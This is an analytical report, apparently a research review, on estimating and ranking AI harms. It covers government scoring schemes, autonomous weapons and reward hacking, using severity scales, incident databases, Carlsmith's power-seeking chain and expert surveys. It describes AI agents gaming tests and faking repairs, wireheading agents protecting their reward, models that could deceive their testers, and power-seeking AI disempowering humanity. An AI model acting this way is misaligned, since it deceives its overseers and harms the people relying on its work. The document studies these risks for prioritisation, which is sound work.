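Each level also covers a wide range of harm, which makes averages misleading. "Severe" runs from about 100 deaths to a million, a ten-thousandfold difference, and "catastrophic" covers both a war that kills two million people and the death of all eight billion. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, while another has an equal chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both average 3 out of 5. If the harm consists of deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, but the second has an expected toll of more than 500,000. Saeri and colleagues report averages of this kind, with three risks tied at 3.49. They also publish the probability of each level, which is safer to use.

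The rubric has no column for some harms. NL Times reports that the Dutch tax authority's demands led to divorces and to children being taken from their parents, neither of which the rubric covers directly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates individual incidents on a related scale, has added a category for psychological harm, but it still misses diffuse harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses.

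The rubric barely covers whether a harm can be undone, except in its environmental column. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes another five-level scale, with a separate check for irreversible harm with cross-border consequences. A similar check would help here, because the financial column can assign the same level to a refunded debt and a permanent one.

One expert in the survey also asked whether to measure harm absolutely or against what would have happened without AI. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates how well the kidneys work in some groups of patients, so they miss out on transplants and some die. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. The harm done by the formula depends on whether those patients would otherwise have had the blood test or no test.

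### Converting harms into money or healthy life-years

Money is the simplest common scale. The $13 million figure is based on how much people demand to accept small risks of death. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $130 a year to do a job with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of death, employers pay an extra $13 million in total for one expected death.

Poorer people tend to accept less money to take the same risk, so local figures would make a death in a poor country count for less. An analyst can avoid this by using one figure for everyone. Harms that nobody accepts for pay, such as internment or the loss of a child to foster care, are harder to price.

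Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life-year, equal to one lost year of healthy life. Each illness has a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. Meduza reports that the people killed in the Zaporizhzhia strike were 19, 41 and 48. If they would all have lived in good health to 75, they lost 56 + 34 + 27 = 117 healthy years.

The same method can give a rough figure for distress in the Dutch scandal. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares illnesses worldwide, gives mild anxiety a weight of 0.03. If 24,000 parents each had mild anxiety for five years (an invented assumption), they lost 24,000 × 5 × 0.03 = 3,600 healthy years. With the same duration and weight, 800 anxious parents would match the loss from the strike.

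Many people will find that conclusion hard to accept. The method also counts the death of the 48-year-old as less than half as bad as the death of the 19-year-old, and it implies that somebody with a serious disability has less to lose by dying. Life-years work well for comparing treatments in a hospital budget, but they depend on moral assumptions that anyone using them to compare AI harms should state.

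### Rights, small harms and the worst off

Some philosophers deny that every harm can be traded off against other harms or benefits. Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, a government may not intern innocent people for their religion, however much security it expects to gain.

European human rights law treats some rights as absolute and others as limited, because almost any policy would be forbidden if all rights were absolute. Even a careful police force, for example, sometimes arrests the wrong person. The ban on torture has no exceptions, but a state may restrict privacy if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The judges in the SyRI case applied that test when they weighed privacy against the fight against fraud.

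Limits on conduct also don't determine how to spend a prevention budget. A foundation that regards both internment and killing civilians as absolutely wrong must still decide which to work against first, and the number of victims is an obvious consideration.

The number of victims matters less if the harms are small. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, during a World Cup match. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt the broadcast, but Scanlon argued that it should be done no matter how many people are watching. Critics answer that people routinely accept small risks of death for minor pleasures, for example by driving to the cinema, even though those trips predictably kill somebody across a whole country.

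A middle position lets lesser harms together outweigh a death only if each is serious enough to be comparable to one. Losing a home might qualify, but a small overcharge wouldn't. Whether small losses can be added together affects how severe faulty work appears. A billing program that wrongly takes $5 from each of ten million customers causes a $50 million loss, which the rubric puts at the same level as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

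The victims' circumstances matter too. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, losing $5,000 hurts a household on $20,000 a year about 11 times as much as one on $200,000. Philosophers known as prioritarians also give extra weight to people who are badly off, even when the loss of welfare is the same. Both adjustments make wrong benefit decisions look worse, because the victims tend to be poor. But they don't necessarily rank the harm to the Dutch families above the harm to the victims of the strike, since a person killed at 19 may be the worst off of all.

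### Whether extinction is far worse than any other disaster

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years, while the second would prevent all of those lives.

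Nick Bostrom put numbers on the idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a population of a billion for a billion years, and each person lives about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives on average. Bostrom applied the argument to any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a permanent dictatorship could belong in the same class as extinction.

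The most common objection is that people who never exist can't be harmed. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but only slightly worse than a war that kills 99% of them. Parfit replies with the example of a country that uses up its natural resources. The policy changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so the people who suffer from it 200 years later would never have existed without it. It has made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. This is a strong reason to care about the welfare of future people, but it doesn't prove that creating more happy people is good in itself.

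Others doubt that the future would be good. If it contained more suffering than happiness, a larger future population would make things worse. People who expect a good future can point to the long decline in child mortality and extreme poverty, but two centuries of progress are weak evidence about the next billion years.

David Thorstad has questioned the size of the numbers. Bostrom's total depends on humanity surviving for a very long time, but many people who worry about extinction also think the risk is high. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that is four billion future lives, fewer than the number of people alive today. Preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Some researchers expect this because they think the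 present is unusually dangerous.

With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, almost any project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction appears better than one that is certain to save thousands of people. But nobody can tell whether a project reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million or not at all, so ranking projects this way would rely on guesses.

Extinction can rank above every other disaster even if we count only the deaths of people alive at the time, and that ranking is consistent with most moral views. Ranking it billions of times higher requires several disputed premises about future people. An analyst who uses the larger figure should therefore also show the result without it.

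### Reporting severity

A severity rating is more useful if readers can see how the analyst reached it. Three steps help:

1. Report a range. Give an ordinary case and the worst credible outcome for each pathway, over the same period.
2. Keep the kinds of harm visible. "Severe for money, substantial for rights" tells readers more about the Dutch scandal than "severe" does.
3. Rank the pathways again with other weights, and say which positions change.

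The last step is quick to do for the two cases with the best figures.

| Way of weighing | Zaporizhzhia strike | Dutch scandal | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level on the rubric | Substantial | Severe | Dutch scandal |
| Money, at $13 million per death | $39 million | About $1 billion | Dutch scandal |
| Healthy life-years | 117 | 3,600 | Dutch scandal |
| Worst harm to any one person | Death | Loss of a home or custody of a child | Strike |

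The financial result is fairly secure, because the Dutch losses would have to be about 25 times smaller to reverse it. But anyone who refuses to add up lesser harms will put the strike first, and better data wouldn't change that. Among the worst credible outcomes, extinction through wireheading and nuclear war both rank above wrong ratings on any count of deaths. Where a permanent dictatorship ranks depends on how much weight the analyst gives to freedom and to people not yet born.

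## Estimating likelihood

Calculating expected harm requires a probability as well as a severity. Analysts can estimate the probability from records of past incidents, models that follow a chain of causes, or expert judgement. Records work best for harms that happen often and get noticed. For a harm that has never happened, analysts have only models and expert judgement, and estimates for the worst AI disasters can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

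### What incident records count

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of AI harm. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system among the suspected causes. Editors record allegations from public sources and don't investigate every claim, so an entry isn't proof that AI caused the harm.

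Editors at the AI Incident Database also work without a fixed definition of AI. Aviation has clear definitions, but people still argue about what counts as AI, so the editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows over time. Robodebt, for example, is hard to classify because its calculation was simple arithmetic.

Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reports that the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. AI harm may well have grown that fast, but the count would also rise if journalists wrote more about AI or if editors searched in new places. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 came from working through older reporting. In the previous three months, an editor at the AI Incident Database (2026) had searched Balkan and other south-eastern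 European news for incidents it had missed. A jump in Balkan entries that spring would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous there. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years also change, so figures downloaded a year apart may show different trends.

An event usually reaches the database only if somebody notices it, suspects AI and publishes an account. When a fake video shows a president surrendering, all three happen within hours. When a claimant loses a payment because of a secret score, people may not notice the event or suspect AI. When a coding agent fakes a repair, people may not notice, let alone suspect AI or publish an account. The share of harm that goes unreported therefore differs between pathways, so multiplying all the totals by the same number would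 not correct them.

MIT's tracker uses the same reports but adds severity ratings. A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. The model's ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the tracker still misses incidents that nobody reported, and its developers warn that voluntary reporting biases the sample. A "negligible" rating can also mean that the reports didn't mention that kind of harm. If the reports on a wrongful arrest don't mention money, the financial loss counts as negligible even if the victim lost a job.

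Both records list separate events, so they miss slow and diffuse harm. If a government's scoring system made ten million people a little more afraid to criticise it, an editor would have no event to enter, because the change would have no specific date and perhaps no victim willing to be named. Counting events also hides their size. The entry for Michigan's MiDAS covers about 40,000 accusations, while an entry for a fake video may cover harm to one person.

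Compulsory incident reporting would make likelihood easier to estimate. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers and deployers to report "serious" incidents to national authorities. But the Act doesn't apply to military systems, so it will add little to the record of incidents involving autonomous weapons.

### What an empty record rules out

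No AI system is known to have killed a million people, but the record is short, so this is weak evidence that the risk is small.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is the same every year and none has happened in ten years. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten such years therefore rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%. A yearly risk as high as 10% would still produce ten years without a catastrophe about 35% of the time. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% would take about 300 such years.

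The 26% is a limit and not an estimate. Ten clean years are also what anyone would expect if the risk were zero.

For AI, the record is even weaker evidence, because the risk changes from year to year. The systems of ten years ago could not plan a cyberattack or fly a drone to a petrol station without a pilot, so their good behaviour is little evidence of how current ones will behave. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any record people can consult will show no extinctions, however high the risk has been.

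A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers many independent cases. If 200 agencies each use a fraud model for five years without a scandal, those 1,000 agency-years rule out a risk above about 0.3% per agency per year. But if all 200 bought the same software, they could all fail together. The record would then be closer to a single five-year trial, which rules out only a yearly risk above about 45%.

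### Multiplying along a chain

If a harm has never happened, an analyst can break it into steps and estimate each one. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Five steps with a probability of 0.5 each give about 3%, while five steps at 0.7 give about 17%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of something unprecedented is 0.5 or 0.7.

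The method works best when someone has measured some of the steps. One example is the pathway in which reward hacking produces faulty work. At Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, a model given a million tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them. Suppose 1% of those cases affect safety-critical software, reviewers miss 5% of them, and 1% of the missed ones seriously injure a person. That comes to 0.04 injuries a day, or about 15 a year. The last three percentages are invented. If each were five times smaller, there would be one injury about every nine years, and if each were five times larger, there would be about 1,800 a year. A study of how often reviewers miss faked repairs would narrow this range far more than a more precise cheating rate would.

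People also tend to forget that the probability of each step should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The chance of all five happening is about 30%, because they are all likely in the half of cases where AI is hard to control. Each step has a 50% chance when considered separately, and multiplying those five chances gives only 3%. That figure is too low because once the first step has happened, the later ones are much more likely than they were at the start.

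### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It covers the period to 2070 and concerns AI systems that gain power over people in ways nobody intended. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
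|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable price, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
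| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most disagreement is likely to be about steps three to five. Carlsmith put the third at only 40% partly because ordinary testing should expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they deceive their testers. The fourth requires that people fail to respond properly to earlier, smaller accidents. The fifth is uncertain because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

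Carlsmith raised several objections to the method. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, which is the mistake in the 3% example above. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the answer regardless of the facts. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is mildly reassuring at best, since someone who already has 5% in mind can easily choose three numbers that produce it. Using fewer steps can also mislead by hiding how many things have to go wrong.

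The chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. A laboratory without strong incentives might still build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or a system that lacks some of the abilities in the first step might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore regards the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. The estimate does not cover disasters in which AI gives too much power to particular people.

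The answer ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first two steps practically certain can set both to 100%, which raises the product to about 10%.

The 5% estimate is less reliable than the breakdown into steps behind it. Two people who disagree about the total can use the breakdown to find the step they disagree on, as they couldn't from the total alone, and evidence about that step can then change somebody's mind.

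### The Delphi study

In expert surveys, respondents estimate the likelihood of a harm directly instead of estimating each step that leads to it. The broadest comparison of AI risks so far is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. About 79% completed all three rounds.

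For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels to show how likely each level was over the five years to late 2030. They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigations. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people claimed expertise in each risk. The published figures are averages of their answers.

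| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks still had at least a 10% chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and adding up the individual estimates would not give it because the risks overlap.

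None of the three worked cases has its own category. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers autonomous weapons along with malware and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so an expert who gave it 21% may have been thinking only of a pandemic. The misalignment category includes reward hacking as one of two examples of how a system can come to conflict with human goals. Government scoring is split among several categories, including discrimination. For discrimination, one expert on AI fairness assigned 70% to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and 0% to catastrophe.

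Financial loss alone can meet the threshold for "catastrophic", and a loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes the argument that lost wages count as damage even if AI benefits society overall. If AI put two million people who each earned $50,000 out of work for a year, their lost wages would come to $100 billion. The averages don't show how many experts were thinking of financial loss and how many of deaths, so the 21.0% can't be read as the chance of a million deaths.

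The figures also look more precise than they are. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, reflects only the variation between experts, not the possibility that most of them are wrong in the same direction. People who study a danger tend to worry about it, and some of these experts had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good general forecasters do.

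Discussion didn't settle the experts' deepest disagreements. In the comments on misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI could carry out sophisticated and sustained attacks on critical infrastructure, while others argued that AI has no goals of its own. The average of 17% therefore combines the views of experts who disagree about whether this kind of danger exists.

### Forecasting tournaments and newer panels

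Some forecasting tournaments include "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to try to correct for specialists' worry. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants in 2022, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, and rewarded accuracy and good arguments. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the tournament's estimates for all dangers combined, including nuclear war and pandemics. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

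Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the probability of AI catastrophes by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, while their panel put it at 5% to 21.5%. But one of the tournaments counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

A newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), allows a closer comparison. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. Its questions in May and June 2026 covered two thresholds, one low and one very high, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

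At the low threshold, an AI-driven event had to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. For experts, this implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031.

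The high threshold was the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

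| Estimate | What counts | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks only | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.0%, or 12% with mitigations |
| LEAP experts, all AI events | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% |
| LEAP experts, all AI catastrophes | Over 10% of people dead | 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
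| Earlier tournaments | At least 800 million deaths in one of them | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

Estimates also vary among surveys that ask only about extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University, and their mean answer before it began was 50.5%. The choice of respondents can evidently affect the results as much as the question does.

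Individual estimates often omit the time frame or conditions needed to compare them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the time frames and conditions differ, all three researchers could agree about the facts and still give these numbers.

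*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. The models' training text includes the human estimates, so their answer is closer to a repeat of those estimates than to an independent one.

### What the gap between estimates shows

Different thresholds explain much of the gap between the Delphi panel and the tournaments, but not all of it. LEAP's lower threshold is 50 deaths, compared with a million in the Delphi study, and both studies use the same financial threshold. LEAP also counted every kind of AI event. Its experts should therefore have given a higher figure than the Delphi experts gave for weapons and cyberattacks alone, but they gave about 16%, compared with 21%.

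Two other differences between the studies help explain the gap in their estimates. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas the Delphi experts could add up smaller losses over five years and include damage to democracy, privacy and rights. The Delphi study also reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

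Some of the gap between estimates reflects real disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI answered the same question, with the same threshold and date. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

Past accuracy doesn't show who is right. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This weakens the case for trusting the low figures, because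 LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk. But nobody has a track record of predicting whether humanity survives, which is a different skill from predicting a test score three years ahead.

Averaging the two groups' estimates would not help much. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which neither group believes and which depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. It is better to work through the decision with each estimate and see whether the answer changes.

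### Ranges for the three cases

The ranges below cover the five years to the end of 2031 and assume that governments and companies carry on roughly as they do now. The ranges are judgements, and the last column gives the basis for each one.

| Pathway | Event | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: wrong rating | A new scheme wrongly penalises at least 20,000 people | 60% to 95% | Three known schemes |
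| Scoring: control | A second government detains at least 10,000 people partly because of automated ratings | 10% to 60% | One known case |
| Weapons: large attack | One attack by autonomous weapons kills at least 50 civilians | 3% to 20% | Expert panel, adjusted |
| Weapons: catastrophe | Autonomous weapons cause over a million deaths, including through escalation | 0.01% to 2% | Expert panels, heavily adjusted |
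| Reward hacking: faulty work | A faked result seriously injures somebody | 45% to 99% | Chain with one measured step |
| Reward hacking: wireheading | An agent protecting its reward permanently disempowers humanity | 0.01% to 0.5% | Expert panel and a guess |

The estimate for wrong ratings has the firmest basis. At least three schemes of this size, in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia, began in the ten years from 2013. At the same rate, the chance of at least one more in five years is about 78%, though with only three cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 99%. The lower end seems unlikely, because these cases came to light in rich democracies with courts and a free press, and similar schemes elsewhere may have gone unrecorded. However, all three had begun by 2016, which may mean that agencies learned from them or that later scandals have not surfaced yet.

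Scoring for control has only one clear precedent, Xinjiang. One case in ten years is compatible with a five-year chance of anything from 1% to 94%, so the count alone is almost useless. Chinese firms that win police contracts are more likely to start exporting, which makes the bottom of that range implausible. But few governments have both the means and the will to detain people on this scale. LEAP's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040, but a country can become authoritarian without using scoring for control.

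Further deaths from autonomous weapons are close to certain while armies keep using them, so it is more useful to estimate how large an attack could get. The estimate starts from the 16% chance of any AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the likely cause, followed by military systems. If autonomous weapons account for a fifth of the 16%, the chance of such an event from them is about 3%. The upper figure allows for the possibility that forecasters have underestimated AI again.

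For a million deaths, the top of the range is about a tenth of the Delphi panel's 21.0%, because that figure also covers other weapons, cyberattacks and purely financial disasters. The bottom matches the lowest tournament estimate. A twentieth or a fifth would be just as defensible as a tenth.

The lower figure for faulty work comes from dividing each of the three invented shares in the chain by five, which still leaves a 44% chance of at least one serious injury in five years. The chance of a confirmed case is much lower, because the injury might never be traced back to a faked test.

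There are no wireheading incidents on which to base an estimate. LEAP's 0.08% to 1% covers every AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the table's estimate rests on a guess that between a tenth and a half of this risk comes from agents that protect their reward. Applying the same share to Carlsmith's central range of 1% to 10% gives 0.1% to 5% by 2070, so most of the danger lies beyond the five years in the table. Anyone who accepts Turner's argument that training doesn't make systems aim at reward would put both the five-year and the 2070 estimates near zero. Repeating experiments like the one on o3 with more capable models could change the assumed share substantially, whereas another survey would mostly collect more guesses.

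## Choosing which risks to work on

The pathway with the greatest expected harm isn't always the best one to work on. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, gives the example of ageing in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but many scientists think it is very hard to prevent, so another year of research might achieve little.

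A problem that is easy to solve can also be a poor choice. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes how a BBC journalist urged people to save energy by unplugging their phone chargers. The physicist David MacKay calculated that if everyone in Britain always unplugged idle chargers, the country's energy use would fall by at most 0.01%.

### The likelihood-by-severity grid

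Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. They place each danger in a cell and deal first with those in the red cells, where both are high. Britain's National Risk Register includes such a grid, and *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) reports that agencies around the world increasingly use these matrices to decide on public warnings.

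*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%, partly because very different risks can get the same rating. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the five likelihood levels then in use in Britain's register. Level 2 ran from 0.2% to 1%, and level 5 covered everything above 25%. Suppose an analyst multiplies these levels by the severity levels from the Delphi study. A 50% chance of losing $500,000, which is an expected loss of $250,000, scores 5 × 2 = 10. A 0.5% chance of losing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $5 billion, also scores 10 (2 × 5).

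Grids can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example with two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the weekly spill would get a higher severity rating and so a higher priority, even though it spills less fuel overall.

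Better definitions of the levels can't fully solve this problem. In a two-by-two grid, for example, probability and severity might both run from 0 to 1, with "high" meaning above 0.5. A risk that scores 0.51 on both has an expected harm of about 0.26 and belongs in the top cell. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 1 belongs in a middle cell, even though its expected harm is 0.49. Risks with equal expected harm lie along a curve, which the straight edges of the cells can't follow.

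The errors are worst when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are unlikely. Suppose the probability and severity of each risk on that grid add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 has an expected harm of 0.09 and gets a medium rating because its probability is high. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 but gets a low rating. Every medium risk on this list has less expected harm than every low one, so a random ranking would be better. AI harms roughly follow this pattern. Cheating by coding agents is common and mostly trivial, while losing control of an advanced agent is improbable but could kill everyone.

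Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains how to make a risk matrix as consistent as possible. Every risk in a red cell must be greater than every risk in a green one, a small change must not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as possible. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. Only the cell for the highest probability and severity is red, and the whole of the lowest row and column are green. Human extinction would therefore be green, the same as a minor injury, if its probability were in the lowest third.

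In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that a grid did not always make risks easier to understand than a short text did. People understood the grid better when the labels on its axes rose as steeply as the risks did, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

Krisper would abandon grids, while Cox advises using them cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating. A grid is still a reasonable way to show on one page which dangers officials have considered, but it is a poor guide to spending because neither axis shows whether anyone can do anything about a danger.

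### What the next grant would prevent

To choose between risks, a funder needs to compare what the next unit of work, such as a grant or a year of research, would achieve on each:

harm prevented = expected harm × share of that harm the next unit of work removes

The figures below are invented. In this example, a foundation has one grant to make and has measured all three harms in the same units. For reward hacking, the foundation assumes a 0.5% chance of losing control of an agent, which would cause 100 million units of harm.

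| Pathway | Expected harm | Share the grant removes | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government scoring | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Autonomous weapons | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Loss of control through reward hacking | 500,000 | 0.05% | 250 |

The weapons have ten times the expected harm of scoring, but the foundation would prevent only half as much harm by spending the grant on them as by spending it on scoring.

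Many philanthropists compare risks by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. If tractability means the share of a risk that one more unit of work removes, multiplying it by importance already gives the value of that work. Multiplying by neglectedness too would count the lack of existing work twice.

80,000 Hours avoids this by defining the factors so that they fit together. Tractability, which it calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents. A $1 million grant is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year but a 1% increase for one that spends $100 million. The next table splits the example's shares into these two factors, again with invented figures.

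| Pathway | Current yearly spending | Increase from a $1 million grant | Harm removed per 1% increase | Share the grant removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government scoring | $10 million | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Autonomous weapons | $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss of control through reward hacking | $20 million | 5% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Neglected problems are often better choices because people tend to take the best opportunities first. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life, according to 80,000 Hours. But a problem may be neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it. Extra work in a very small field can also become more productive as the field grows, for example when a second researcher can check the first one's results.

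Work on a risk can also increase it, making the share removed negative. Scared Straight, an American programme, showed young offenders what life in prison was like. They committed fewer crimes afterwards, but similar teenagers who had not taken part improved more, so the programme probably increased crime. By one estimate, it cost society more than $200 for every dollar spent. A grant to make fraud scores more accurate could also backfire if an authoritarian government used the improved method to find its critics.

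This comparison, like a ranking by expected harm, is misleading when one option is broader than the other. "Combating malaria" looks more promising than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. A funder should therefore compare a narrow project on drone recognition errors with an equally narrow scoring project, such as one on faulty debt notices.

### Choosing when the estimates are fragile

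The ranking in the invented example depends heavily on a guess about the chance of losing control. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the grant for reward hacking prevents 50 units of harm instead of 250, and reward hacking drops from first place to last. It comes first only if the chance is above 0.4%, and it comes last if the chance is below 0.2%. The five-year range suggested earlier for wireheading, 0.01% to 0.5%, includes values that would put reward hacking first and values that would put it last.

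80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when its estimates for the two differ by a factor of about 100. It treats a factor of about 30 as a close call. In the example, the best option is only 2.5 times as good as the worst.

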